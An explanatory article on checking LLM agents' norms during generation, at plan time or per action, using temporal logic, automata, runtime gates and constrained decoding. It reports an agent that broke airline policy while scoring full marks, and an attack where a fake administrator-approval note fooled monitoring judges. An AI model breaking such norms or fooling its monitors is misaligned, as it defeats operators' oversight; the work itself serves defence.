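# Where to check an AI agent's norms: during generation, before execution, or at each action

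## Norms, traces and the three places to check an agent

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model act in the world. The model receives a request and a list of tools, which are functions such as "cancel this reservation" or, on a robot, "close the gripper". It carries out the request by calling these tools one after another. Because many of these calls are hard to undo, the people who deploy an agent usually put it under norms, which are rules that require, forbid or permit some conduct. They can write a norm into the model's instructions as ordinary prose and hope the model follows it. They can also turn it into a specification, a formula that a separate program checks.

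Norms of this kind mostly govern how the agent reaches a result, so a correct result is no evidence that the agent kept them. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A user asked an airline agent to cancel two reservations. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.4-mini and had the airline's policy in its prompt, looked up both, moved one to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, and cancelled both without checking whether the passenger had already flown part of either trip. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, and this run got full marks. To catch the fault, a checker needs the trace, which is the ordered record of the agent's actions with their arguments and results.

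Take an airline service agent with four norms:

- N1: refund a fare only to the original payment method.
- N2: cancel a reservation only after a status check on that same reservation shows that the passenger has flown none of its flights.
- N3: after cancelling, send the customer a written confirmation before the session ends.
- N4: keep total compensation per customer per day at or below $200.

The agent on τ²-bench broke N2. N1 is a stricter version of a retail rule that *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses as a test case. The paper's rule also allows a refund to an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the paper's rule in its system prompt but still tried to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account when the user demanded it.

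### From tokens to effects

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one token and appends it to the text. At some point the tokens form a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments in a fixed format.

Kamath and colleagues describe what happens next as a loop. The runtime, an ordinary program wrapped around the model, finds the tool call in the model's output. A tool runner executes the call, which deletes the reservation from the database or moves the money out of the account. The runtime then adds the result to the model's prompt as text, and the model generates again from there. When the output contains no tool call, the text goes to the user and the loop stops. Some agents first have the model write a plan for the whole task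 before it calls any tools.

Only execution changes anything outside the program. Before then, the agent has produced just text, which the software can discard with no loss except some computing time, so all three places for a preventive check come before execution.

### What a check has to work with

The earliest place to check an agent is during generation, while the text is still incomplete. Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, has the model produce the tool's name and then the arguments one at a time. Once the call is complete, Agent-C appends it to the trace so far and passes the result to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can make a logical formula true. If the extended trace cannot satisfy the specification, Agent-C discards the tokens back to the tool's name and lets the model try again. This token-level control requires access to the token probabilities.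 Commercial providers do not expose all of them, so with their models Agent-C resamples the entire call. A check during generation has more to go on when the model is writing a single call, which follows a trace of real results, than when it is writing a plan, where the check has only the steps written so far.

A check on the finished plan can also consider later steps, and it runs before any tool does, but it doesn't have the tools' results. He et al. compensate with tool contracts, which state what must hold before a call and what will hold after it returns. Their plans are graphs that branch on possible results, and their verifier follows every branch. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation, computes how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if the answer is under 24 hours. The verifier rejects it because no path to the cancellation checks whether any flights have already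 been flown. The verifier's approval is only as reliable as the contracts, and it applies only if the agent then follows the plan.

The last place to check is between each proposed action and its execution. Here a monitor, a program that keeps the trace, has the proposed call with its final arguments and the actual results of all earlier actions. It can block the call, substitute another or hand the case to a person. It has no information about what the agent will do next.

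A fourth option is to check after execution, which can audit an agent's actions but not prevent them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, sorts checks by whether they happen before, during or after execution. Checks made after execution may use the same checkers as live ones, as in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), which runs them on both live calls and recorded sessions.

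### Writing the norms as formulas

Stating a norm formally requires statements that are true or false at each step of the trace. For a reservation r, let cancel(r) be true at a step where the agent calls the cancellation tool on r. Let clear(r) be true where a status check on r returns "no flights flown", and confirm(r) where the agent sends a written confirmation about r. Each step holds one call, so no two of these are true at the same step. For simplicity, assume that every cancellation that runs also succeeds.

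Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, joins such statements with operators about order. In 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out the definitions that most later work uses. For any formulas p and q:

- G p, "always p", is true if p holds now and at every later step of the trace.
- F p, "eventually p", is true if p holds now or at some later step before the trace ends.
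- p U q, "p until q", is true if q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that one.

A prohibition typically becomes "always not", and a duty becomes "eventually", often with a condition in front. N3 is a conditional duty:

G (cancel(r) → F confirm(r))

In words: at every step, if the agent cancels r, then it eventually confirms r. N2 takes a little more:

(¬cancel(r) U clear(r)) ∨ G ¬cancel(r)

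The agent does not cancel r until a check has cleared r, or it never cancels r. The second half is needed because "until" requires its right-hand side to come true at some point. Without it, a session about lost luggage, with no status check and no cancellation, would violate N2. Xiao and colleagues use "until" without this second half in an example about approving refunds, and point out that their formula requires an approval to occur.

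Copying patterns from the older logic of infinite traces can also cause mistakes, because a pattern may mean something different on a finite trace. For example, "always eventually p" means that p keeps recurring on an infinite trace, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it means only that p holds at the last step.

The r in these formulas matters as much as the operators, because without it a status check on one reservation would license the cancellation of another. LTLf has no variables, so the checker needs a separate copy of N2 for each reservation. He et al. avoid the copies with a first-order formula requiring every cancellation call to have an earlier status check with the same reservation number and the result "true". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests five generic templates of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval" and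 concludes that precision requires tying the approval to a specific object and a time window. N2 has no time window, so a check made before departure would still clear a cancellation made after departure.

N1 involves simpler timing but needs data that is harder to obtain. It becomes G (refund(r) → original(r)), where original(r) is true if the refund's destination matches the payment method on file. That information may not be in the record of calls, so Kamath and colleagues let a specification query the tool's own database just before the call.

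N4 limits a daily total. Xiao and colleagues handle such limits with a counter outside the formula, so the formula contains only the true-or-false statement "the total is at most 200". The counter has to persist between sessions because a customer may return later the same day.

All of this assumes that the formula captures the norm its author intended, but Dantas and colleagues report that translations by language models often don't.

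### From a formula to an automaton

A checker uses an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time, so it does not reread the whole trace at every step. De Giacomo and Vardi build the states from parts of the formula. For short norms, a person can apply the same idea by hand, writing down after each step what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy.

The automaton starts with N3 as the formula left to satisfy. A step that is not a cancellation leaves N3 unchanged. If the agent cancels r, the remaining formula is N3 together with F confirm(r), which requires a later confirmation. That requirement stays until the agent confirms r, which leaves only N3 again. These are the only two possible remainders, so the automaton has two states, "nothing owed" and "confirmation owed". A state is accepting if its remaining formula is true when the trace ends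 there. With no steps left, an "always" is true and an "eventually" is false, so "nothing owed" accepts and "confirmation owed" does not.

N2 has three remainders. The remainder is N2 itself until the agent successfully checks the status of r or cancels r. A successful check changes it to "true", since nothing the agent does later can break the norm. Cancelling r without that check changes it to "false", a sink from which no continuation leads to an accepting state.

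A checker can therefore report more than yes or no. In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) distinguish four verdicts on a prefix, the part of a trace recorded so far. These are temporary satisfaction, permanent satisfaction, temporary violation and permanent violation. "Confirmation owed" is a temporary violation because the agent can still repair it, while the sink of N2 is a permanent one.

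In the worst case, the number of states in the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026). Xiao and colleagues avoid building the automaton by storing only the current remainder and rewriting it after each call, so the computation per call doesn't depend on how long the session has run. Their checker sometimes reports a permanent violation late, because it does so only when the remainder simplifies to "false", and the simplifier may need a few more steps to reach that result.

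### Two traces judged by hand

A customer holds reservations A and B and wants to cancel A. In the first session the agent does everything right.

| Step | Call and result | N2 for A | N3 for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up A: credit card on file | temporary satisfaction | temporary satisfaction |
| 2 | Check status of A: no flights flown | permanent satisfaction | temporary satisfaction |
| 3 | Cancel A: done | permanent satisfaction | temporary violation |
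| 4 | Refund A to the same card: done | permanent satisfaction | temporary violation |
| 5 | Send confirmation for A: sent | permanent satisfaction | temporary satisfaction |

The session ends after step 5 with both automata in accepting states, so the trace complies. If a checker had blocked the agent because of the temporary violation at step 3, the agent could never have cancelled anything.

In the second session, the agent looks up A, runs the status check on B by mistake, learns that the customer has flown no flights on B, and cancels A. The copy of N2 for B is now permanently satisfied, but this doesn't affect the copy for A, which moves to the sink state because A was cancelled without first being cleared. Running the correct check afterwards doesn't change that. The agent then refunds the fare and closes the session without writing to the customer, so N3 fails too. N3 fails only at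 the close, so a confirmation sent one call earlier would have satisfied it.

A monitor could have stopped the cancellation, because it can evaluate N2 from the proposed call and the results already on record. He and colleagues work through a similar case. Their monitor adds the proposed cancellation to the trace as a tentative entry with no result. It finds no earlier status check on that reservation, so it blocks the call and reports the missing check to the agent. The agent runs the check, which returns "true", and the monitor allows the second attempt. The agent broke N3 by not sending a message, so there is no comparable call to block.

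### What the formulas leave out

A formula sorts traces into those that satisfy it and those that do not. This suits obligations and prohibitions better than permissions. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) points out that nobody can violate a permission. A checker therefore has nothing to test. Suppose the airline decides that a supervisor may authorise a refund to a different card. N1 then has to be weakened so that a refund must either go to the original method or follow a supervisor's waiver. The permission appears only as an exception to the prohibition. De Giacomo and Vardi identify a related limit in LTLf. Because its formulas describe only what happens in a run, they can require that an action's precondition held whenever the action occurred, but they cannot express that the action is possible whenever the precondition holds.

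Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that losses like this may make temporal logic unsuitable for real norms. His test case is an invented privacy act that forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses the offence if the collector destroys the data before looking at it. The act also forbids collecting medical information without permission to collect personal information. In his example, someone without a court order collects both kinds and destroys the personal data unread. The act excuses collecting the personal data but not the medical data, because destroying the personal data does not create a permission after the fact. Governatori's formalisation, which translates "permitted" as "will eventually happen", classifies the whole episode as compliant.

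Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that this shows only that the translation was bad. They write three formulas that classify every run as fully compliant, weakly compliant (the collector repaired each violation) or in violation, and the awkward case counts as a violation. Their answer works for checking traces, and it does so by replacing "has permission to collect personal information" with "has a court order" throughout. If the act later gained a second ground for permission, someone would have to find and edit every formula that relied on the first.

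Joshi and Finin (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, prefer to keep these notions explicit. They observe that widely used policy engines such as Rego and Cedar cover only permissions and prohibitions, and they propose a policy language for agents that also includes obligations and dispensations, where a dispensation releases an agent from an obligation.

Combining norms into a single formula also causes problems for duties that arise only after a violation. Suppose the airline adds a rule that an agent must alert a supervisor after wrongly cancelling a reservation. If the author joins this rule to N2 with an "and", the combined formula becomes false at the wrongful cancellation and stays false whether or not the agent sends the alert, so it can't distinguish repaired violations from unrepaired ones. Separate formulas, as in the reply by Alechina and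 colleagues, preserve this distinction. De Giacomo and colleagues offer a more general remedy in an extension of LTLf with regular expressions, where one constraint can refer to the verdict on another. The duty to alert can then take effect when N2 reaches permanent violation.

Such duties apply only once the trace contains a violation. When Xiao and colleagues' monitor rejects a call, it removes the call from the trace, so an agent whose attempt to cancel the reservation was blocked has nothing to report to the supervisor. The duty matters where a wrongful cancellation can still happen, for instance because the status check returned a wrong answer or because the agent can reach the cancellation tool without going through the monitor.

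## Sorting norms by what a check can guarantee

N1 to N4 read much alike, but no single kind of check can guarantee all four. Before placing a check, its designer can ask four questions about the norm:

- Does every violation show in a finite prefix of the trace?
- Does the verdict depend on tool results that do not yet exist when the model writes its plan?
- Is it enough for the checker to stop actions, or must it also cause them?
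- Can a program compute the norm's predicates exactly, or does a fallible model have to judge them? (A predicate is a true-or-false statement in the formula, such as clear(r).)

A norm is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. N1, N2 and N4 are safety properties, and for each the irreparable prefix ends with the refund, cancellation or payment that broke the rule. N3 is a liveness property, or eventual obligation, which means that every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. The agent can always still send an overdue confirmation.

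One formula can contain both a safety part and a liveness part. For example, the version of N2 without its second half forbids cancellation before a clear check (safety) and requires a clear check at some point (liveness). Alpern and Schneider showed in 1987 that any property can be split into these two parts, so a designer can always separate them and treat them differently.

| Norm | Violation shows in a finite prefix? | Needs results missing at planning time? | Is stopping actions enough? | Exact predicates? |
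|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1, refund to original method | Yes, at the refund | Yes, the payment method on file | Yes | Yes |
| N2, cancel only after a clear status check | Yes, at the cancellation | Yes, the status result | Yes | Yes |
| N3, confirm after cancelling | No, only when the session ends | Only whether the cancellation succeeded | No, someone has to send the message | Only with a fixed message template |
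| N4, at most $200 a day | Yes, at the payment that exceeds the cap | Yes, the day's total so far | Yes | The sum, yes; what counts as compensation, perhaps not |

Some of these answers depend on the tools as much as on the norm. If the agent writes its confirmations as free text, a model has to read each message and judge whether it confirms the cancellation. If the airline gives the agent a tool that fills in a template, the checker only needs to look for a call to that tool. Similarly, checking N4 takes only arithmetic unless the agent waives a baggage fee, in which case someone has to decide whether the waiver was compensation.

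### Three meanings of "complete"

Calling a check "complete" can mean that it lets no violating behaviour through, that it never stops compliant behaviour, or that it covers every norm. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker use the standard names for the first two properties, soundness and transparency, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). A monitor is sound if everything it outputs obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeyed the policy.

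Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that blocks every call is sound for N1, N2 and N4. Combining it with the other property is hard, and most of the impossibility results below depend on requiring both.

Soundness and transparency don't guarantee coverage. A monitor can be sound and transparent for N1, N2 and N4 while the agent ignores N3 because nobody wrote N3 down. Coverage also has to include every route to an action. If the agent can issue refunds through a general database tool as well as the refund tool, a formula that mentions only the refund tool misses refunds made through the database. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a runtime enforcement framework called FORGE, whose guarantee depends on complete mediation (every action passes through the monitor) and faithful observation (the monitor's record matches what happened).

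### Monitors that can only stop a program

The theory starts with Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). It considers mechanisms that only observe a program's steps and terminate the program before a violating one, and concludes that they can enforce only safety properties.

The monitor observes only the current run, so the policy must be a condition on single runs. This excludes limits on information flow, which depend on what would have happened in other runs. The monitor also can't observe future steps. It must therefore reject any unacceptable prefix of a run, even if some continuation would make the run acceptable, because the program might stop before then. Finally, any rejection must come after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions define a safety property.

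Schneider illustrates the limit with a seller who must serve customers who have paid. Once a payment has arrived, a monitor can block every action except serving, but it cannot make the seller serve, since the seller may stop acting.

Monitors for agents usually refuse a call and let the agent continue instead of terminating it. Schneider found that this variant, in which the monitor notifies the program instead of halting it, does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies. He also showed that several halting monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so an airline can add a monitor for a new prohibition without weakening the old ones. This is not guaranteed for monitors that insert their own actions, because an action inserted for one norm may violate another.

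### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions that it did not attempt. By combining the two, the monitor can report to the program that an action went through, hold it back, and release it once the whole sequence has become acceptable. For N3, the monitor would report the cancellation as done without carrying it out, wait for the agent to write the confirmation, and then release both. If the agent never wrote the confirmation, the cancellation would not be carried out.

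In this way an edit automaton can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property if and only if infinitely many of its prefixes are acceptable, so the monitor always has a later chance to release what it holds. The class includes every safety property and some eventual obligations. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) equates it with the response properties, a standard class in temporal logic.

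Overlapping obligations can fall outside the class. Suppose a program must close every resource it opens, but always opens the next one before closing the previous one. It meets every obligation, but some resource is always open, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release the actions. An agent that always cancelled another reservation before confirming the previous one would cause the same problem. In theory, the problem disappears on finite runs, such as customer sessions, but the monitor might have to hold every action until the session ends.

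Tool-calling agents present two more serious obstacles. First, a monitor cannot try out some actions without affecting the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should never have gone out. Second, in interactive applications, an action has to return a value before the program can continue. For these applications, their earlier report, *Edit Automata* (2003), recommends a stricter standard that it calls precise enforcement, under which the monitor must let each action of a compliant run through before it considers the next.

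An agent that calls tools one at a time may need the result of one call to make the next. If the cancellation tool returns the refund amount and the confirmation must quote it, a monitor that suppressed the cancellation would have to invent the figure. Ligatti and colleagues prove that, under precise enforcement, even a monitor that can insert and suppress actions enforces only safety properties if the program may attempt any sequence of actions.

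### Gates before irreversible actions

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) models enforcement for AI agents as a gate that receives each proposed action before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. An allowed action is irreversible. A prefix is good if some compliant run begins with it, so a prefix that has broken no norm is still bad if no compliant completion remains. Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent for a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise the policy's good prefixes. The theorem assumes that the gate receives the correct value of every predicate.

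Ray's example of a policy outside this class is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", which has the same shape as N3. The proof compares two runs:

1. In one run the agent proposes a payment and then a confirmation. The run is compliant, so a transparent gate has to allow the payment.
2. In the other run the agent proposes the same payment and never proposes anything again.
3. At the moment of the payment the two runs are identical, with the same empty history and the same proposal. The gate therefore makes the same decision in both and allows the payment.
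4. In the second run the money has now gone, no confirmation follows, and the gate cannot take the payment back. It has let a violation through, so it is not sound.

If the gate blocked the payment in the second run, it would also have to block it in the first, which breaks transparency. Substituting a different action also breaks transparency, and substituting an equivalent payment leads back to step 3. Random decisions do not help, because the gate would have to allow the payment with probability one. An edit automaton avoids this problem by holding the payment until the confirmation appears, but irreversibility and the need for results rule that out.

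The same reasoning covers every policy that is not a safety property. Any such policy has a violating run in which every prefix is also the start of some compliant run. A transparent gate therefore has to allow each step, and so it allows the entire violation.

Ray's runs may go on forever, but N3 has to hold by the end of a session, so a gate can partly enforce it. If closing the session is an action the gate can block, then "never close while a confirmation is outstanding" is a safety property that the gate can enforce. As with Schneider's seller, though, the agent may sit idle while the gate keeps the session open. And if the customer disconnects or the server crashes, the session ends without any call for the gate to block.

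### Counters and caps

N4 is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it if the gate can recognise its good prefixes. It can do this with one counter per customer per day and a trusted clock. Without the clock, an agent could supply its own date and start a fresh allowance at any time.

Running such a check is easy, but Ray shows that analysing the specification beforehand can be much harder. A designer's most basic question is whether a set of rules can ever block anything. No algorithm can answer this for every set of rules that uses two counters, if the counters can go down as well as up and the rules can test them for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so one can write rules that reach a violation exactly when a given program halts, and an algorithm that always answered the question would solve the halting problem.

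Ray also identifies a large class of rules for which the question is decidable, using memory polynomial in the length of the specification. Counters in this class only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and one customer's counters do not affect another's. Two simplifications make the analysis possible. Once a counter has passed its cap, its exact value no longer matters, so for N4 in whole dollars the analysis needs only the values 0 to 200 and a single value for "more than 200". Since customers are independent, if any customer can exceed the cap, a run with only one customer can show it.

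Per-customer caps, rate limits and rules such as "send nothing after the user revokes access" belong to this class. N4 would leave this class if the airline let the agent cancel unused vouchers and subtract them from the day's total. The gate would still work, but Ray's result would no longer guarantee that a tool can analyse the rules.

### A plan as a held-back action

The gate in Ray's proof fails because it must decide about the payment before there is any evidence of what will follow. A plan verifier avoids this problem because it examines a finished plan, in which the cancellation and the confirmation are both written down and neither has run. The whole plan is in effect one held-back action. The verifier can approve a plan in which every cancellation leads to a confirmation and reject one in which some branch ends without it. Unlike an edit automaton, it doesn't have to fake any results,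 because the model wrote the plan without expecting them. A plan check can therefore certify that a plan, as written, satisfies N3, which the gate cannot enforce.

Schneider excluded this kind of analysis from his class of mechanisms because it uses information about future steps, and he left open how much power that adds. Ligatti and colleagues give part of the answer. In their example, someone has inserted instructions into a program to close all open resources at every exit. A monitor that can only halt the program may now safely let it open a resource. The prefix "open" violates the policy on its own, but every run the program can still produce will correct the violation. In general, such a monitor can accept a violating prefix if it can determine that later actions will always correct it.

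A certified plan serves the same purpose as the inserted instructions if the runtime executes only that plan. The monitor can then allow the cancellation because the confirmation will follow. If the agent can leave the plan, any sequence of calls is possible again, and the monitor can enforce only safety properties.

A run can depart from the plan for reasons other than the model. The mail server may reject the message, or the session may end after the cancellation. In the theory of edit automata, releasing a held sequence cannot fail halfway, but a runtime executes a plan one call at a time, starting with the cancellation. The certificate for N3 therefore covers only the plan and every run that follows it to the end. A run that stops between the two calls still leaves a customer without a confirmation.

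The plan check has a different limit for N2, because the branch of the plan that applies depends on a status result that is not yet available.

### Why deadlines need an enforcer that can act

If the airline tightened N3 to require the confirmation within ten minutes of the cancellation, the norm would become a safety property, because a violation would be detectable as soon as ten minutes had passed without one. A gate still could not enforce the norm, because it cannot stop the ten minutes from passing.

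Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built this observation into the theory by dividing events into those a monitor can control and those it can only observe. They compare two policies. The first forbids logging in for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by refusing logins, even though it controls neither the failure nor the clock. The second requires a delivery within three time units of a request. If three ticks of the clock pass after a request without a delivery, the run is still compliant, so a transparent monitor must allow it. A fourth tick without a delivery violates the policy, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick.

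Basin and colleagues derive a narrower notion of safety from this, in which an event the monitor can only observe must never turn a repairable run into an irreparable one. A monitor that can only halt the system can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold: the policy is safe in this sense, an algorithm can decide which finite prefixes are still acceptable, and the empty trace complies. For policies written as finite automata, a program can test whether these conditions hold. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so testing large policies may take impractically long. For temporal formulas with time bounds, the problem is harder still, EXPSPACE-complete.

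A monitor can enforce a deadline by halting the agent if the deadline is counted in steps instead of minutes, as Schneider noted, because the monitor can stop steps but not time. For example, a gate could enforce "confirm within the next three calls" by refusing any call except the confirmation once two calls have passed. If the agent then does nothing, it still satisfies the rule as formally written, but the customer gets no confirmation.

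To guarantee that the message is sent, the enforcer must be able to send it. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) labels each event by whether an enforcer can observe, suppress or cause it. N1, N2 and N4 need calls that the enforcer can suppress, and the ten-minute rule needs a confirmation that the enforcer can cause. The ten-minute rule also needs an enforcer that runs on its own timer, because an ordinary gate runs only when the agent proposes a call, and an agent that has stopped proposing calls is the most likely to miss the deadline. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, describes enforcers that can issue commands at any time, not only in response to an action by the system.

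The airline could start a timer at the cancellation and have a program send a template message after nine minutes if the agent has sent nothing. This loses a little transparency, since the agent might have written in the tenth minute and the customer may now receive two messages. The enforcer needs the customer's address, the details of the cancellation and access to the mail system. A monitor may be unable to insert an action because it lacks something the action requires, and Ligatti and colleagues give a secret key as an example. The enforcer also fails if the mail system is down for the whole ten minutes.

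### When a model has to judge

All of these guarantees assume that the predicates are correct. When a predicate depends on meaning, such as whether a free-text message confirms a cancellation, the gate has to rely on a model that gives each proposed action a risk score. The gate blocks the action if its score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through (misses) but blocks more compliant actions (false blocks).

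Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to this trade-off. For given information about an action, each miss rate has a lowest achievable false-block rate, and combining judges that use the same information cannot lower it. Better information can help. In one experiment, Ray used 123 pairs of tool calls. Within each pair, the calls and instructions were identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output. A judge that isn't told the source can do no better than chance. When told the source, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 56.1%.

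Small miss rates also add up over a session. If a judge misses each violation independently with probability β, the probability that at least one of H attempted violations gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^H. With a 5% miss rate and 20 attempts, this is 64%.

A designer can still obtain a statistical guarantee by calibrating the threshold on known violations. To keep the chance of an unsafe session below δ, the method holds the miss rate per step to δ/H, where H is the number of steps in a session. The guarantee holds on average over sessions and calibration samples, and only if violations in use resemble those in the sample. It may also be useless in practice, because with too few examples the only threshold that qualifies blocks everything. To avoid this at a 5% target, the method needs at least 19 known violations for single actions and 399 for sessions of 20 steps.

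Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in agents' tasks. At the 5% target, all 23 blocked everything. This is due more to the small data set than to the quality of the judges, since only 35 of the instructions were violations and each calibration used half of them. At 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. The judges had only the instructions, whereas a deployed gate would also have the history of calls, so these figures may not apply to it.

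An attacker can also undermine the calibration. When Ray added to the judges' input a 16-token note claiming an administrator's approval, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges. The calibrated guarantee holds under such an attack only if the designer has a proven bound on how much the attack can raise the miss rate and sets the threshold to allow for that increase.

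Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes with and without gates. A gate using a 3-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3-billion-parameter judge's gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For a gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge, the numbers were 29 and 22, not a significant difference. Ray proves that an ungated agent's logs, even combined with the judge's scores, are not enough to determine how well a gate will work, because two agents may behave identically until the first block, when one stops and the other tries a new violation. A designer who relies on a judge therefore has to test the agent with the gate running.

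## Constraining the text of a plan as the model writes it

Constrained decoding checks a plan while the model is writing it. Before the model writes each token, software removes every token that could not lead to a compliant plan, and the model chooses from the rest. If the constraint and the software are correct, the model cannot finish a plan that violates the constraint. The plan may still be poor, and removing tokens can make it worse.

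### From a norm to a token mask

Part of the work happens once, before the model starts. A compiler turns the constraint into an automaton or, for nested formats such as JSON and program code, into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can also match brackets at any depth. A second program works out how the model's tokens line up with the steps of the automaton or grammar. The rest happens at every token:

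1. The software finds the automaton's current state from the text so far.
2. It lists the tokens after which no valid text is possible. This list is the token mask.
3. It sets the probability of each masked token to zero and divides the other probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again (renormalising).
4. It samples a token from the result, appends it and updates the state.

If p(x) is the model's probability for token x and A is the set of allowed tokens, the software samples an allowed x with probability

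q(x) = p(x) / Σ p(y), with the sum over all y in A.

Suppose an airline agent is about to write the first action of a plan, and the model assigns a probability of 60% to "cancel", 30% to "check", and 5% each to "confirm" and the end marker. N2 forbids cancelling before a status check, so the software masks "cancel". The other three probabilities add up to 40%, so the software divides each by 0.4, which raises "check" to 75% and "confirm" and the end marker to 12.5% each.

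Real tokens complicate the second step, because a model may write "cancel" as two tokens, "can" and "cel", or use one token that finishes an action's name and starts the next. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) handles this with a table that its tool, GreatGramma, builds in advance. In the paper's example, a grammar has two symbols. B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, and C is an "a" followed by one or more c's. The token "aba" completes a B and starts a second symbol that could be a B or a C, so its entry in the table lists BB and BC. During generation, GreatGramma finds which sequences of symbols the grammar allows next and looks up the tokens that can produce them. In the airline's plan, it would mask "can" at the start but keep the token "c", because "check" also begins with "c".

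### N2 and N3 as a mask

The example here is a plan about one reservation, with the actions check, cancel and confirm and a marker that ends the plan. It assumes for now that the status check will show that the passenger has flown no flights. Running the automata for N2 and N3 side by side gives three usable states and a fourth, the violation sink of N2, which the mask keeps the model from entering.

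| State | check leads to | cancel leads to | confirm leads to | Allowed with two or more actions left | Allowed with one action left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked (start) | Checked | violation | Unchecked | check, confirm, end | check, confirm, end |
| Checked | Checked | Owed | Checked | check, cancel, confirm, end | check, confirm, end |
| Owed | Owed | Owed | Checked | check, cancel, confirm | confirm |

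The last column differs from the one before it because plans have a maximum length. If the plan has reached "Checked" and has room for only one more action, cancelling would break neither norm immediately but would leave no room for the confirmation. The plan would then be at a dead end, a prefix that has broken no norm yet but has no compliant completion.

To avoid dead ends, the software computes for each state the smallest number of actions needed to reach a state where the plan may end. This distance is 0 for "Unchecked" and "Checked", 1 for "Owed" and infinite for the violation state. The software allows an action only if the distance from the next state is no greater than the number of actions that will be left. With one action left, cancelling would lead to "Owed" with no actions left, so the software masks cancelling. The same rule excludes the violation state however many actions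 are left.

An empty plan also satisfies both norms. The designer can add the formula F cancel to make the model plan the cancellation the customer requested. The distance from the start then becomes 3, and with a limit of three actions the only plan left is check, cancel, confirm. With a limit of two, no plan qualifies, and the software can report this before the model writes anything.

The automaton grows quickly with the number of reservations, because each reservation has its own copies of N2 and N3. With three usable states per reservation, ten reservations give 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. The software can avoid building them all by running ten small automata and masking any action that one of them rules out, but this can miss dead ends. If a confirmation for reservation A is outstanding and the plan has room for two more actions, neither automaton rules out cancelling B, because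 each would need only one more action afterwards. But the plan would then need two confirmations and have room for only one. For N2 and N3, the software can catch this by adding up the number of actions each automaton still needs, because each confirmation covers a single reservation. Other norms may need the combined automaton.

### Searching for a good plan among the valid ones

The distance rule comes from *TRIDENT*, also titled *ABS* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025). The distance is a number of tokens. In one of the paper's examples, a text must contain "cat" (one token) and "politician" (three tokens) before its end marker (one token), so the distance from the start is 5.

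A mask alone lets the model put off an obligation until the last possible moment. TRIDENT therefore adds the mask to a beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable, and it raises the scores of tokens that bring a text closer to acceptance. The strength of this push depends on the distance d and the number r of tokens left:

α = α_min + (1 − α_min) · min(1, (d/r)^γ)

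At α = 1, a helpful token gets roughly the highest score available at that step. With α_min = 0.5 and γ = 1, a text that needs one more token has α = 0.55 when ten tokens are left, 0.75 when two are left and 1 when one is left. When the search ends, TRIDENT ranks the finished texts by the model's original probabilities. Collura and colleagues prove that the output satisfies the formula whenever the length limit is at least the distance from the start. They do not prove that the output is the most probable text that satisfies it.

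In one experiment, models had to write a sentence using given words in a given order. Llama 8B with TRIDENT succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 83.3% for GPT-4, 73.9% for GPT-4o and 99.8% for o1, a reasoning model. On four measures of similarity to human-written references, the Llama sentences scored slightly higher than the larger models' on two and lowest of all on one. In a separate test with GPT-2, TRIDENT took 20% to 80% as long as Ctrl-G, an earlier method that uses a second statistical model to estimate whether the finished text will be valid.

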